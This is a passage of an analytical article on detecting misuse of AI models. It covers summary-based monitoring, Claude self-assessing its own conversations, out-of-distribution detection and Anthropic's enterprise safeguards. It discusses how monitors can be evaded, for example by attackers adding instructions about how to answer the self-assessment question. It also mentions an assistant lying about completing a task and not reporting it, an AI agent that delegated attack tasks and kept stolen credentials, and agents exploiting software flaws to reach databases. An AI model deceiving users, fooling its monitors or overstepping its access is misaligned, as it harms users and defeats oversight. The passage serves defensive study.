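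The system first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. Its instructions list harms to look for and tell it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example, which weren't on the list. If reviewers agree that a report looks suspicious, they read the conversations it cites and a random sample of the user's other conversations. People who checked individual summaries judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm.

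Neither Sumers and colleagues nor Anthropic's 2025 overview of its safeguards mentions a detector that compares conversations with a reference set. The closest method in the overview is used to investigate serious misuse, and it compares signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity with typical usage. Some developers may still use OOD detection on conversations, since companies have good reason to keep some of their monitoring secret.

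### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also looked for unforeseen harm by asking Claude to assess its own conversations, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation included a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output.

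Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The team reports that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers.

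The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it isn't recall in the usual sense. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations and makes no false accusations. Self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80, and it may also catch some or all of the 20 that the classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 82%. Any of those 20 that it catches presumably count as false positives. The figures leave out harm that both models miss. That could be a substantial amount if the stronger classifier is also a Claude model, for the same reason that ensembles of preference models miss the errors their members share.

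An OOD detector measures how closely a conversation resembles its reference set, not whether the conversation is harmful. Self-assessment should therefore do much better on a plain request for help secretly reading a partner's messages, and it has no obvious reason to flag a bread recipe in Swahili. Its one-sentence explanation should also help reviewers work faster. In principle, the OOD detector is better at catching harm that Claude doesn't recognise, provided that the conversation looks unusual. Nobody has compared the two on the same conversations, and MOOD's recall figures come from test sets built around particular failures, so they aren't comparable with the 78%.

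The two methods also suit different cases, depending on whether the user or the assistant is at fault. The assessment, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is about harmful requests. But if a user asks for a playlist and the assistant lies about having created it, the request is harmless. An assistant that had learned to deceive its users might also fail to report its own lies. An OOD detector doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty, although the ones Feng and colleagues tested caught very few of these lies.

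O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a related objection about jailbreaks. A small external classifier is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same model judges the exchange immediately afterwards, and the method relies on the request for a judgment to end the attacker's influence.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that models often answer requests they correctly identify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. This suggests that a model may still recognise harm after giving a harmful answer. But those models were judging a user's question, whereas a model assessing its own answer still has the whole attack in its context, and an attacker could include instructions about how to answer the safety question. Keeping the wording of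 that question secret may help a little. Zhang and colleagues give only an illustrative version of their instruction, and Sumers and colleagues withheld theirs to make such attacks harder.

O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's own reasoning can't override. An OOD score could be one such control because it comes from a formula rather than the model's judgment, but an attacker can still try to write prompts that score low. Self-assessment also runs after the response, so it can find misuse but can't stop the first harmful answer.

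### Looking for misuse across many requests

Methods that score one conversation at a time have trouble detecting a harmful project split into ordinary requests. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) addresses this problem for business customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported its public beta on 24 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention screened requests individually, while EFS adds automated monitoring for malicious patterns across requests. As an example of what this monitoring is meant to catch, Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

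Combining scores from several requests can help a detector catch harmful projects. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for ordinary requests and 0.5 for requests in a harmful project. With a 1% false positive rate, a detector catches about 3% of the harmful requests individually. If it adds up 25 independent scores from the same user, the total for a harmful project averages 12.5 with a standard deviation of 5, and the detector catches about 57% of harmful projects at the same false positive rate.

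Adding up scores has two weaknesses. It makes harmless but unusual users stand out too, so an office that works in Swahili would accumulate a high total. It also misses the fake charity whose requests are all ordinary, because 25 average scores make an average total. Catching the charity requires a monitor that looks at what the requests achieve together, which is closer to what Anthropic says EFS does.

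When EFS finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, and the conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's staff can't read them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the system's optional features don't change how the model behaves. A false alarm therefore takes up an investigator's time, but the user still gets an answer.

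The customer's team may also be better placed than Anthropic to judge a case. For example, it can find out whether an employee had permission to test the company's defences, which may not be clear from the conversation. Pogorelec says the monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The article gives no figures for recall or false alarms.

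The theft of a customer's credentials is also difficult to detect from single requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that such thefts are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. OOD detection is well suited to this, with the customer's own past traffic as the reference set. If an office always writes in Swahili, its usual requests would look familiar, but those of a thief using its account to write malware in English might not. Anthropic doesn't say whether EFS measures abnormality this way.
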